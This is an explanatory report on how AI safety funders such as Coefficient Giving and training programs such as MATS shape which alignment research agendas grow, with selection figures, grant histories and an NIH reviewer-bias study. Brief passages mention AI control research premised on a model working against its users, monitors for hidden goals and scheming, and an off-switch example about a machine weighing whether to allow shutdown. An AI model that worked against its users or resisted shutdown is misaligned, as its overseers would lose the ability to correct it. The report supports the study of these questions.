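# How funders and mentorship programs amplify the champions of AI alignment agendas

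## Research agendas, their champions and their backers

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and keep doing so once the systems are more capable than the people checking them. The field is young and its methods have little in common. Some researchers prove theorems about idealised agents, others run experiments on commercial chatbots, and members of each group often doubt that the other's work will matter. Many researchers outside the AI companies need help to start or expand their work, such as a foundation that pays salaries or a training program that sends them newcomers. Funders and training programs therefore have a large say in which approaches grow, and they have to decide without much agreement on which approaches work.

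### Why the approaches are hard to compare

Alignment researchers have no test that can settle their disagreements the way a vaccine trial can settle an argument between two teams of developers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates two questions that any such test would have to settle: what a model should be aligned to, and how anyone could tell whether it is.

Researchers use the word "misaligned" in at least two ways. Some apply it to a model that departs from a target fixed in advance, such as its developer's instructions, whether or not harm follows. Others apply it to a model whose behaviour turns out badly for people or for society. If a model advises every landlord in a city on rents, does exactly what each landlord asks, and rents rise citywide, it is aligned in the first sense but arguably misaligned in the second. Two groups could therefore study that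 model carefully and disagree about whether anything needed fixing.

Developers usually cannot write down exactly what they want from a system, so they train it on a measurable stand-in, and the system may learn the stand-in instead of the aim. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that tests have the same problem, because a benchmark for alignment needs a formal statement of the true objective, which nobody has. It draws the strong conclusion that precise measurement is impossible except for simple, well-specified tasks, which are not the tasks that worry alignment researchers.

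So researchers measure a proxy, such as how often a model lies in a staged scenario, and infer from it how the model would behave if it had real power. That inference is the weakest step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) counts such inferences among the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy" tasks found throughout alignment work, where a reviewer cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Human researchers face these tasks too, although the paper is mainly about AI agents that do alignment research, and it predicts that their errors will be harder to spot than human ones.

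The systems of most concern, those far beyond human ability at nearly everything, may not exist yet. An experiment on a current model bears on them only if the behaviour carries over, and researchers disagree about how much does. They also disagree about how hard alignment is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports little scientific consensus on that question and quotes the AI company Anthropic, whose own stated range runs "from very easy to impossible". Researchers near the easy end will see steady repairs to today's models as most of the job, while those near the other end will see the same repairs as irrelevant. No experiment available now would force either group to change its view.

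### Agendas and champions

Without a common test, work in the field gathers around research agendas. A research agenda is a sustained line of work built on one view of what the alignment problem is and how to attack it. Anyone who wants to see how many there are can consult *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a series of annual surveys, which sorts some 800 links into entries. (Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and call it shallow for that reason.)

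A typical entry gives an agenda's theory of change (how the work would reduce risk), its general approach and some of the people involved. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability*, the theory of change is that researchers can soon build monitors, such as ones that detect hidden goals, using light tools for reading and steering a network's internal activity. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute, and the entry contrasts the pragmatic approach with that field's older ambition of reverse-engineering the whole network. In AI control, another agenda, researchers assume that a model may be working against its users and look for ways to get useful work from it safely anyway. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what an ideal agent is, mostly done without experiments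 on current models.

A champion is a researcher who publicly backs an agenda, keeps working on it through doubt and recruits others to it. The champion need not have invented the agenda. Ryan Kidd, co-founder of the training program MATS, makes a similar distinction in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Kidd calls the few people who turn a theoretical argument about AI risk into a new line of experiments "connectors", and cites Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, for his work on AI control. He calls most researchers "iterators", who advance an existing line. Kidd counts the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda as an iterator, yet Nanda has worked with about 60 trainees through MATS alone. That kind of recruiting may matter as much to an agenda's growth as the original idea.

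A champion can be committed to an agenda without being confident that it will work. Credence is the probability of success that the champion privately gives the agenda, while commitment is what everyone else can see, namely the years spent, the talks given and the students taken on. The two can differ widely without any dishonesty. Suppose a researcher gives agenda A one chance in ten and agenda B one chance in four, and that five people already work on A and two hundred on B. The researcher's choice depends on how much one more person would raise each agenda's chance of success, and a sixth person on A may well raise it more than a two-hundred-and-first on B. The researcher can therefore sensibly spend a career on A while thinking B more likely to succeed.

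Funders also reason this way. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, says the organisation took an interest in AI safety about ten years earlier because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A newcomer sees the commitment but has to guess the odds behind it, and a champion who needs recruits has some reason to leave odds of one in ten out of the pitch.

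### Two kinds of backer

Two kinds of backer help champions grow their agendas. Grantmakers fund people and organisations. Mentor-led programs supply trainees whose living costs are already covered and who work on problems the mentor helps choose.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). Smith dates its start to 2011, with a forerunner called GiveWell Labs. It began funding AI safety work in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and became independent in June 2017. Most of its money has come from Tuna and Moskovitz, though it now also advises other donors.

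Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving, and is a fair example of money following a person. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, gives a rough estimate of $350 million in 2026 for the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy.

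MATS is a research fellowship in AI alignment, governance and security in which newcomers work under a chosen mentor. *Applying to MATS* dates its start to late 2021. The name then stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and the program was a trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative with one mentor, Evan Hubinger, and a handful of students. Hubinger picked the reading, chose the earlier papers and posts that participants wrote up, and judged the results, so the program began with one researcher's view of the problem. MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, and the program has a hundred mentors.

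MATS planned its largest program so far for summer 2026, with 120 fellows (trainees, formerly called scholars) and 100 mentors. MATS says about 2,200 people applied. It moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 and had 527 alumni by May, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Fellows work full time for ten to twelve weeks, and many stay on for another six to twelve months.

The most important unit for an agenda's fate is the stream, a group of one or more mentors and their fellows who share a research agenda. Fellows join MATS through a stream, so choosing a mentor largely means choosing an agenda. Streams differ greatly in how much freedom they give fellows. In one stream, on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the project's direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. In others, the mentor proposes several projects and also considers the fellow's own ideas.

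Funders and mentorship programs have ties to each other. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $195,000 to support MATS when it was still a two-month program, and then $1,008,127 for the second cohort, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. MATS lists Shlegeris and the director of Longview's AI program as board members. Such ties are normal in a small field where the experts all know one another. But a grant and a cohort of trainees may reflect overlapping opinions, so an outsider who treats them as independent endorsements of an agenda will sometimes count one opinion twice.

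### What it means to amplify an agenda

Amplifying an agenda means increasing the number of people working on it without adding evidence for it. Suppose a champion has two colleagues, a grant pays for ten more, and a training program sends six fellows for the summer. Nineteen people now work on the agenda instead of three, but their arrival gives no new reason to think it is sound. Their research may later produce evidence for or against it.

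Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving, happens to describe this well. The organization explains that "a coefficient multiplies the value of whatever it's paired with." By that analogy, more funding adds no value to an agenda that has none.

A grant is some evidence that the work is good, since somebody looked into it before paying for it. But where a goal is very hard to measure, such as lowering the chance of a global catastrophe, the same organisation finds formal estimates of cost-effectiveness less useful for single grants and relies more on qualitative comparison. A grant then shows the rest of the field that a well-informed person thought the work promising. That judgement should be counted only once. People are misled when they treat the size of the team and the number of its papers as further evidence, because the grant paid for the team and a team of that size was bound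 to produce that many papers.

Amplifying an agenda also changes the field's portfolio, which is the way its people and money are spread over agendas. Kidd likens MATS to an index fund, which holds a little of everything, and put about a quarter of the program at the start of 2026 in evaluations (tests of what models can and will do), another quarter in interpretability, and the rest in control, governance, security and work on the nature of agents. A monoculture is a field in which most researchers share the same assumptions and methods, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. A field with many agendas can still be a monoculture. Ten agendas may use ten different techniques but all assume that dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. If that assumption is wrong, all ten fail.

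Besides backers, benchmarks and AI companies also influence which agendas grow. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* points out that benchmarks can keep some lines of research going and marginalize others. AI companies influence research by hiring for the skills they want. An agenda that grows after a large grant might therefore have grown without it.

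### The dispute

One argument for concentrated backing is that it gives ideas a serious test. Three people working part time on a hard agenda will probably get nowhere, and their failure will teach the field very little because it could be put down to lack of effort. If a champion persists and a backer provides more people, there is enough work to judge after a few years. Kidd has some sympathy with this argument. In the interview, he maintains that the field's central bets still need more people, and that it would be a mistake for a strong iterator to drop one of them to look for a new paradigm.

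The other view is that the same backing narrows the field and ties it to a few leaders. Newcomers go where there are places and salaries and learn to see the problem as their mentors do, and some later become mentors themselves. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) adds that counting funders is not enough to show whether funding is too concentrated, because each funder's size and how far recipients rely on it also matter. Kidd also sympathizes with this view and thinks that AI safety has in the past concentrated too heavily on particular agendas. A person can hold both views, either about different agendas or about the same agenda at different times.

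Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether trainees stay with their mentor's agenda. If most of them move on within a year or two, a popular mentor is training researchers for the whole field, and there is much less reason to worry about narrowing. Another is whether the range of research has narrowed as funding and training places have grown. Counting the people working on an agenda doesn't settle this, because an agenda can gain people every year and still lose its share of the field. A third is whether champions and trainees change course when results disappoint. The case for speed depends heavily on this, since a quick test is of little use to people who will carry on regardless. The fourth is whether other people continue the work when a leader leaves or a funder withdraws, or whether it stops.

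## How mentor-led training assigns newcomers to agendas

Fellows join MATS through a stream, so the program's choice of mentors strongly influences which agendas newcomers learn. MATS staff do not know every branch of alignment well enough to choose mentors alone, so they choose advisors, who rate prospective mentors. The mentors then choose fellows, and the fellows often choose specific projects. MATS calls this process a "chain of trust", and staff provide input and oversight at every stage.

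This arrangement means that somebody who knows the work makes each decision, but it also gives the advisors' opinions a lot of influence. If the advisors think an agenda is promising, its mentors get places and pick people who like the agenda. A dozen new researchers are soon working on it, even though only the advisors had the job of comparing it with the alternatives.

### Choosing the mentors

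For the Winter 2024-25 round, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. Together they asked for about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have 80. Staff listed roughly 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. These 12 came from nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers, and most worked in several areas. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on some kind of interpretability and one on agent foundations.

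Most advisors rated only applicants whose work they knew. For each applicant, they could give a score from 1 to 10, a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, and their confidence in the rating. The median application had four reviewers. MATS normally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some applicants who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because staff suspected that their panel was biased. In neglected areas, staff paid special attention to the specialists' scores.

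With so few reviewers, one sceptic can considerably change an applicant's chances. If three advisors give an applicant 7 and a fourth gives 3, the average drops from 7 to 6, and the applicant goes from near-certain acceptance to a group from which MATS picks only some.

MATS also used the ratings in deciding how many fellows each mentor got. For returning mentors, staff also considered the opinions of past fellows and of MATS's research managers, who support fellows and mentors during the program. A mentor who does the job well can therefore expect a larger group next time, regardless of how the agenda's prospects have changed. MATS accepted at least one latecomer because that person was "very prominent in the field".

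After some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, the round ended with 38 mentors and 77 fellows. The average number of fellows per mentor has since fallen, though a popular mentor may still get many. MATS had 57 mentors for 98 fellows in summer 2025 and planned for nearly as many mentors as fellows in summer 2026.

### Advisors who are also mentors

MATS at first kept the advisors' names private. In the comments under its account of the process, a reader objected that totals, such as how many advisors worked on control, gave outsiders almost nothing to judge the panel by. The reader asked MATS to name the advisors, or at least those willing to be named. MATS staff replied that they had promised confidentiality and that advisors would be more candid "without fear of bias or reprisals". They compared the system to anonymous peer review at a journal, where integrity depends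 on the editors, and said the MATS team and its main funders filled that role. The reader answered that most peer review in the history of science was not anonymous, and that anonymous review does not have a great track record.

MATS later named ten of the twelve; the other two asked not to be named. The ten include Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, all of whom are on MATS's list of mentors for Winter 2026. So some of the people who rated prospective mentors were prominent mentors themselves.

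Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored their ratings of themselves. These rules limit self-interested ratings, but they do not correct for advisors who sincerely think their own kind of research matters most, as champions tend to. Since MATS keeps individual ratings private, outsiders cannot check whether advisors scored their own areas more generously.

### Choosing the fellows

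Mentors used to choose fellows with little central screening. In the summer 2025 round, each mentor independently reviewed the applications to their stream. An applicant to an earlier round noted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* that the process could differ a lot between mentors.

That changed in summer 2026, when MATS began reviewing applicants centrally before the streams saw them. The detailed figures come from *MATS fellow selection*, an anonymous analysis of the program's application records published online in May 2026. MATS tells applicants that its acceptance rate is about 4–7%, which is consistent with the 5.7% in the analysis, and its application page for Winter 2027 describes the same sequence of central evaluation, mentor review and matching. The figures on applicants' preferences come only from the anonymous analysis.

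| Stage, summer 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 |
| Reached the streams | 804 |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking from a stream | 519 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

These counts come from the analysis's page on applicant numbers. Another page of the analysis lists 1,059 people as reaching the streams, so the figures in the middle of the table are less certain than those at the ends.

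A language model did much of the early screening. It removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then graded the rest. On the empirical track, by far the largest and meant for experimental work, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS also adjusted the research score for relevance. Applicants with experience close to the streams they wanted kept their full research score, those from an adjacent area kept 85% of it, and those from a distant one kept 60%. In total, 638 empirical-track applicants reached the streams. The adjustment makes sense because the program is short and fellows have little time to catch up, but it favours people who already lean towards an agenda over equally able people who would be new to it.

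The central review kept mentors from considering most applicants. Nearly 1,200 people passed the first screen but went no further, including perhaps a few whom some mentor would have wanted. Mentors chose among the rest by setting tests, holding interviews and ranking their preferred candidates, and they turned down about three-quarters of those who reached them. They also saw the language model's recommendation on each applicant but were free to ignore it. They had to be far more selective than the model, since only 3% of its favourable recommendations to a stream ended with that stream ranking the applicant.

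Mentors also followed the central score only in part. When an empirical-track applicant whom a stream ranked is compared with one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score in 82% of pairs across the whole pool, where chance would give 50%. Among applicants who had reached the streams, the figure was 68%. The 82% overstates how well the score predicted mentors' choices, because it includes applicants whom the score had already cut and who had almost no chance of being ranked.

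Individual streams differed even more. The analysis compares the score with how mentors in 25 streams ranked their applicants, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The results range from 0.88 to −0.60, and seven are negative. All but one of these rankings covered 13 people or fewer, so some of the spread is surely chance. Still, preferences did seem to differ by research area. Interpretability mentors favoured mathematics and research skill, while mentors in control and oversight put more weight on software engineering and soft skills.

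Neel Nanda, a prominent mentor, ran a separate admissions process. Nanda's stream took applications early and put about 32 candidates through five weeks of online training before choosing who would continue, according to DMANET's mailing-list notice *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). The central records include 23 of Nanda's trainees, 14 of whom failed the central screen. Streams still ranked eight of the 14, probably in most cases through Nanda's own process. Streams ranked none of the 892 other empirical-track applicants who failed the screen and had no special route around it. Nanda may have seen ability that the score missed, or may have wanted something else. Either way, a well-known champion could bring in people whom the central review would have rejected.

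### Did fellows get the stream they wanted?

Applicants who reached the last stage could rank the streams they preferred, and the analysis compares those rankings with the streams that 108 people eventually joined. Most of them, 66 people (61%), joined one of their top three choices, including 40 (37%) who joined their first choice. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower.

The remaining 18, or 17%, were counted as joining a stream that was not on their list, but according to the notes to the analysis, they had not submitted a list. The 17% is therefore not evidence that MATS sent people to agendas they did not want. Among the 90 who submitted a list, 44% joined their first choice and 73% joined one of their top three. The figures leave out people who turned down an offer, some of them possibly because they disliked the stream.

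So MATS does not appear to push many newcomers into agendas they don't want. Its influence comes earlier, through the number of places each agenda has. In summer 2026, at least 314 people applied to Redwood Research's stream, which ranked four of them. At least 60 applied to Abram Demski's stream on agent foundations, which ranked 13. Redwood researchers also mentor in a large joint stream, so the gap in places is smaller than it looks. If placements depended only on what applicants wanted, far more people would have gone to Redwood's stream than to Demski's.

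Champions also influence people's preferences. People can only rank streams that exist, and they are more likely to have heard of a mentor who writes and speaks a lot. Many also seem to have had loose preferences. A substantial minority matched with a stream they had not picked at the first stage, though this was partly because most of them did not have to pick any.

### Inside a stream

What fellows do depends heavily on their mentor. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, by a participant in the fourth MATS program, describes three roles that mentors want filled: an engineer to carry out their experiments, an assistant to help develop their agenda, or a near-independent researcher to find useful questions in their area. The participant had the impression that junior mentors more often wanted near-independent collaborators, while senior mentors with a settled agenda wanted engineers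 or assistants.

The difference affects how an agenda spreads. An engineer adds to its output but may get little practice in asking whether it makes sense, while a near-independent researcher gets that practice and could end up disagreeing with the mentor. Fellows did not always know which role they had taken. Some expected more direction than they got, and others wanted more freedom but were given a ready-made project.

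Even the roles that give trainees more freedom limit what they can work on. One mentor who replied to the post hoped to help trainees develop their own alignment ideas, but wanted them to join existing projects or start new ones close to the mentor's interests. The mentor told anyone planning to work out ideas from scratch, "I'm probably not the best mentor for you."

Streams in 2026 still follow much the same pattern. For summer 2026, Demski planned to discuss the state of his research with fellows and settle on a topic by the second week. At the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tries to explain neural networks mathematically, the mentor and fellow choose a project that suits the center's goals and the fellow's preferences. In autumn 2026, the mentors of a stream on scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of its own aims) set the direction themselves and required every project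 to fit a research plan they had already published. A biosecurity mentor in the same round offered wide latitude but had to agree to the project.

The joint stream run by Anthropic offers fellows more choice. In summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects at the start. Fellows could also pitch their own, and had about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences. Whoever had pitched a project became its main mentor and had the most say over its milestones. A newcomer can therefore compare several leaders' ideas, unlike someone who joins a single-mentor stream. But those leaders pitch projects they already want done, and a newcomer with a week to decide will probably rely on the leaders' reputations.

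Nanda's five weeks of early training can also supply people to interpretability research beyond his own group. Arthur Conmy, who runs another interpretability stream, planned to interview candidates from the training whom Nanda could not take.

The mentor's opinion counts again when the main program ends and fellows can apply for a funded extension. *Applying to MATS* puts the share who continue at about 75%. Selection depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. The decision is important because the extension accounts for around 60% of all the time fellows spend in MATS. Fellows are supposed to have a lot of autonomy during the extension, but a fellow who has come to doubt the agenda must first be accepted, and so has an obvious reason not to voice that doubt during the main program. The blind review offers some protection, since the reviewers don't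 know whose student they are judging.

Recommendations from inside the field also help people get into MATS. In the summer 2026 records, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was more strongly linked to selection than any other type of reference. These referees may know better what the work requires. They may also recommend people who think as they do, and the records don't show how much each explanation contributes.

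### Are insiders better judges, or just biased?

The same problem arises with grant reviewers, and the evidence there is much better. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2013) studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of working scientists score the applications, and the scores almost always determine which ones get funded. Li asked whether reviewers who work close to an applicant's topic are better informed about it, biased towards it, or both.

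In her simple model, a committee funds a project only if it expects the quality to exceed some bar, *U*. It relies on a reviewer who gets an extra benefit, *B*, whenever a project in their own area wins funding. The reviewer therefore recommends any such project with an expected quality above *U* − *B*. If the bar is 7 and the bias is worth 1, the reviewer recommends projects expected to score above 6. The committee can sensibly follow this advice as long as the recommended projects average more than 7. If the bias is too large, a recommendation is so uninformative that the committee does better to ignore it. How much bias the committee can tolerate depends on how much the reviewer knows.

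To measure the two effects, Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She also needed to measure the quality of each project, including the unfunded ones. Applicants for large NIH grants have to do so much preliminary work that they often publish the research even if they are turned down. Li therefore matched each application's title to papers that the applicant published soon afterwards, before a grant could have affected them, and used their citations to measure quality.

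A simple comparison would still mislead, because reviewers, like everyone else, cite good scientists more often. Li got around this by using the difference between permanent and temporary committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence, while temporary members come in as needed and have similar scientific qualifications. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Suppose two permanent members have cited one applicant and two temporary members have cited another. If the first applicant does better with work of equal quality, the likely reason is that the reviewers close to that applicant had more influence.

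Li found evidence of bias, since each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality would. But committees were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones when a permanent member worked in the area. Li estimated that removing the influence of closeness would lower the quality of the research that the NIH funds by 2–3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate the costs of bias".

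The NIH evidence supports MATS's decision to ask insiders and suggests that a panel of outsiders would choose worse. It also suggests that MATS was right to worry about its panel's biases, since the NIH reviewers were good at the job but still biased. The Winter 2024-25 results show no simple favouritism. Interpretability had as many advisors as control and red-teaming, yet MATS accepted only 7 of 24 applicants in interpretability, against 11 of 18 in oversight and control. Without a separate measure of applicant quality, nobody can tell whether the advisors were hard on their own area or it had more weak applicants.

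That missing measure is the main obstacle to applying Li's result to alignment. She could check reviewers' judgement against later citations, which are an imperfect guide to good medical research but come from outside the committee. In alignment, citation and paper counts partly reflect how many people the same advisors and funders have already backed. Mentors' ratings of their fellows have a similar weakness, because the mentors chose those fellows.

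One advisor's enthusiasm or dislike also counts for more at MATS, where a typical applicant had four reviewers, than at the NIH, where a committee has 25 to 50 members and considers 40 to 80 applications at a meeting. Some MATS advisors compete for fellows with the people they are rating, which gives them a reason to mark down a rival as well as to favour a friend. Li allowed for rivalry at the NIH and found that favouritism was stronger, but the balance might differ at MATS because it has so few places.

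Li's estimate also covers only people who applied. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she warned that a field that looks like a club may discourage students who would have been good at it. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, she told Jessica Love that a scientist who expects reviewers to be biased against her field may put less effort into her research and her application. Similarly, an alignment researcher with an unfashionable agenda might look at the list of advisors and decide not to apply to MATS as a mentor.

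## How a grantmaker's judgement shapes which agendas grow

A MATS mentor gets a few trainees for a season, whereas a grant can pay for a whole staff. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder wants the people who know most about the work to make the decisions. Li's NIH results support relying on such insiders, but one grantmaker's bias has even more influence here than one advisor's does at MATS.

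Grantmakers also look for people to fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Most of that money depends on a "tiny number" of advisors to vet projects and headhunt founders. Coefficient Giving also uses talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals through *Project Tailwind*, its call for people to start AI safety organisations. So a grantmaker's view of what matters can take effect before anyone has written a proposal.

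### Money that lets a leader hire

General support is money that an organisation's leader can spend without asking the funder to approve each project. It is the simplest way to back a champion, because the champion then decides whom to hire and what they work on.

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, shows how much a funder will commit based on its opinion of a leader. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June 2026 and the grant to July. Resolution had almost no record of its own, so Coefficient Giving was judging the founders and their plan. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the time from first conversation to confirmation at six weeks. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the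 group needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, although it has noted that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source.

The founders plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, according to their launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. A handful of research directors will set the direction of their own areas, hire for them and report to Irving. The areas under consideration range from game theory to the mathematics of how networks learn, but all aim to find principled reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in testing will also behave well in the world. The founders think safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and they worry that their own organisation could narrow in the same way.

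They also expect to recruit from the small pool of experienced researchers that other new groups need, and don't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. Some of Resolution's growth will therefore probably leave other agendas with fewer researchers.

### A call that names the wanted topics

A funder can also announce what it wants and wait for applicants. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourites and put a dagger next to three others, for which it set a high bar. It advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally pick one with a star.

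Four of the five areas in adversarial machine learning, in which one team attacks a system and another defends it, had a star. One was control evaluations, the kind of work Redwood Research is known for. Only one of the seven areas on making models more transparent had a star. The daggers went to more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence. Agent foundations had no area of its own.

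Open Philanthropy wanted new agendas because it saw an "important and salient possibility" that none of the current approaches would be enough. A high bar for new agendas may still make sense, since most probably fail and reviewers will struggle to spot the exceptions. But it also discourages people who might supply an alternative. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said its priorities would probably change.

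Li's method could not detect this kind of bias, because when a researcher sees a dagger on a topic and chooses another, there is no application on the first topic to compare.

A call for proposals can also draw people away from a popular approach. When Open Philanthropy asked for new ways to find what a network represents, the most widely studied approach was sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into many components, each meant to stand for one concept. The funder focused its call on going beyond them.

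### Paying for training and for what follows

Open Philanthropy recommended $23,648,000 over two years for MATS in May 2025, according to a copy of the grant notice in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. It also recommended two grants totalling $2,321,550 for research projects by the Winter 2024-25 cohort, or about $30,000 for each of the cohort's 77 fellows.

Funding MATS as a whole doesn't directly favour any agenda, because the program's advisors and mentors decide who works on what. But grantmakers can influence those decisions in other ways. MATS disclosed that the advisors who rated prospective mentors for that cohort included people from grantmaking organisations.

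Funders also influenced which fellows stayed on. In spring 2024, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement and independent funding to get an extension, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. The funding generally came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants. Of the 50 fellows who applied, 36 continued. A fellow whose topic appealed to neither funder probably had few other places to ask for money.

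One of those two funders, the Long-Term Future Fund, is now closing. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is starting with a seed grant of about $1 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed ten times the Long-Term Future Fund's total.

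Graduates may then move to an employer with the same backer. A fellow who trains under a Redwood mentor and takes a job at Redwood moves from one Coefficient Giving grantee to another, and the funder's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Founders can follow a similar path. Open Philanthropy funded Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment, and people from Timaeus later co-founded Resolution. A funder learns from each grant who does good work, so it has good reason to back the same people again, but a newcomer with a different agenda then has to compete with people the grantmakers already know.

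### One grant and the people it trained

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Open Philanthropy was explicit about backing Russell himself. In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, it described him as more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would make the subject respectable and attract researchers.

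The grant probably made a real difference. Russell had about $2.1 million from three other sources, $1.5 million of it spread over ten years, but most of it already had a use. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce the center without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, so the grant may only have helped the center start sooner.

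Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisors would consider CHAI's reputation reasonably good. Both conditions concern the center's standing, not whether its approach to alignment was correct, which would have been much harder to check in two years.

*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) sets out that approach. Most AI systems pursue a fixed objective, which causes harm when the objective is wrong. Russell wants machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. The formal version is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is.

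Uncertainty could make a machine safer. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the user switch it off first, the user blocks the bad case and the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, provided the user knows which case is which.

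Open Philanthropy gave CHAI another $200,000 in 2019 for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, partly for student training. By June 2022, two other funders in the same community had given CHAI less than $1 million between them, according to the forum entry *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. CHAI had about 25 PhD students by then, some of whom held outside fellowships, so Open Philanthropy's money cannot account for every student's training.

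Russell's reports for mid-2020 to the end of 2021 and for the year to spring 2023 name ten people who finished and moved on:

- Three became professors, at MIT, Oregon State and Carnegie Mellon.
- Three took postdoctoral posts, at Cornell Tech, Stanford and Berkeley.
- Two joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.
- One joined Cruise, a self-driving car company.
- Adam Gleave went to FAR.ai, a new organisation for AI safety research.

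The first report lists all six people who left as PhD students, although one, Karthika Mohan, had been a postdoc. CHAI (2021) also announced that two research engineers were leaving, one for a master's degree at ETH Zurich and the other for Google Research.

An employer's name is weak evidence of whether someone still works on Russell's ideas, and CHAI itself never worked only on them. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) lists assistance games as one of five research areas, next to subjects such as recommender systems and cooperation between several agents. Gleave and Michael Dennis, one of the two who joined DeepMind, worked with Russell and others on a simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs. The grant clearly helped to train researchers, many of whom got good jobs, but the evidence that it spread the assistance game is weaker.

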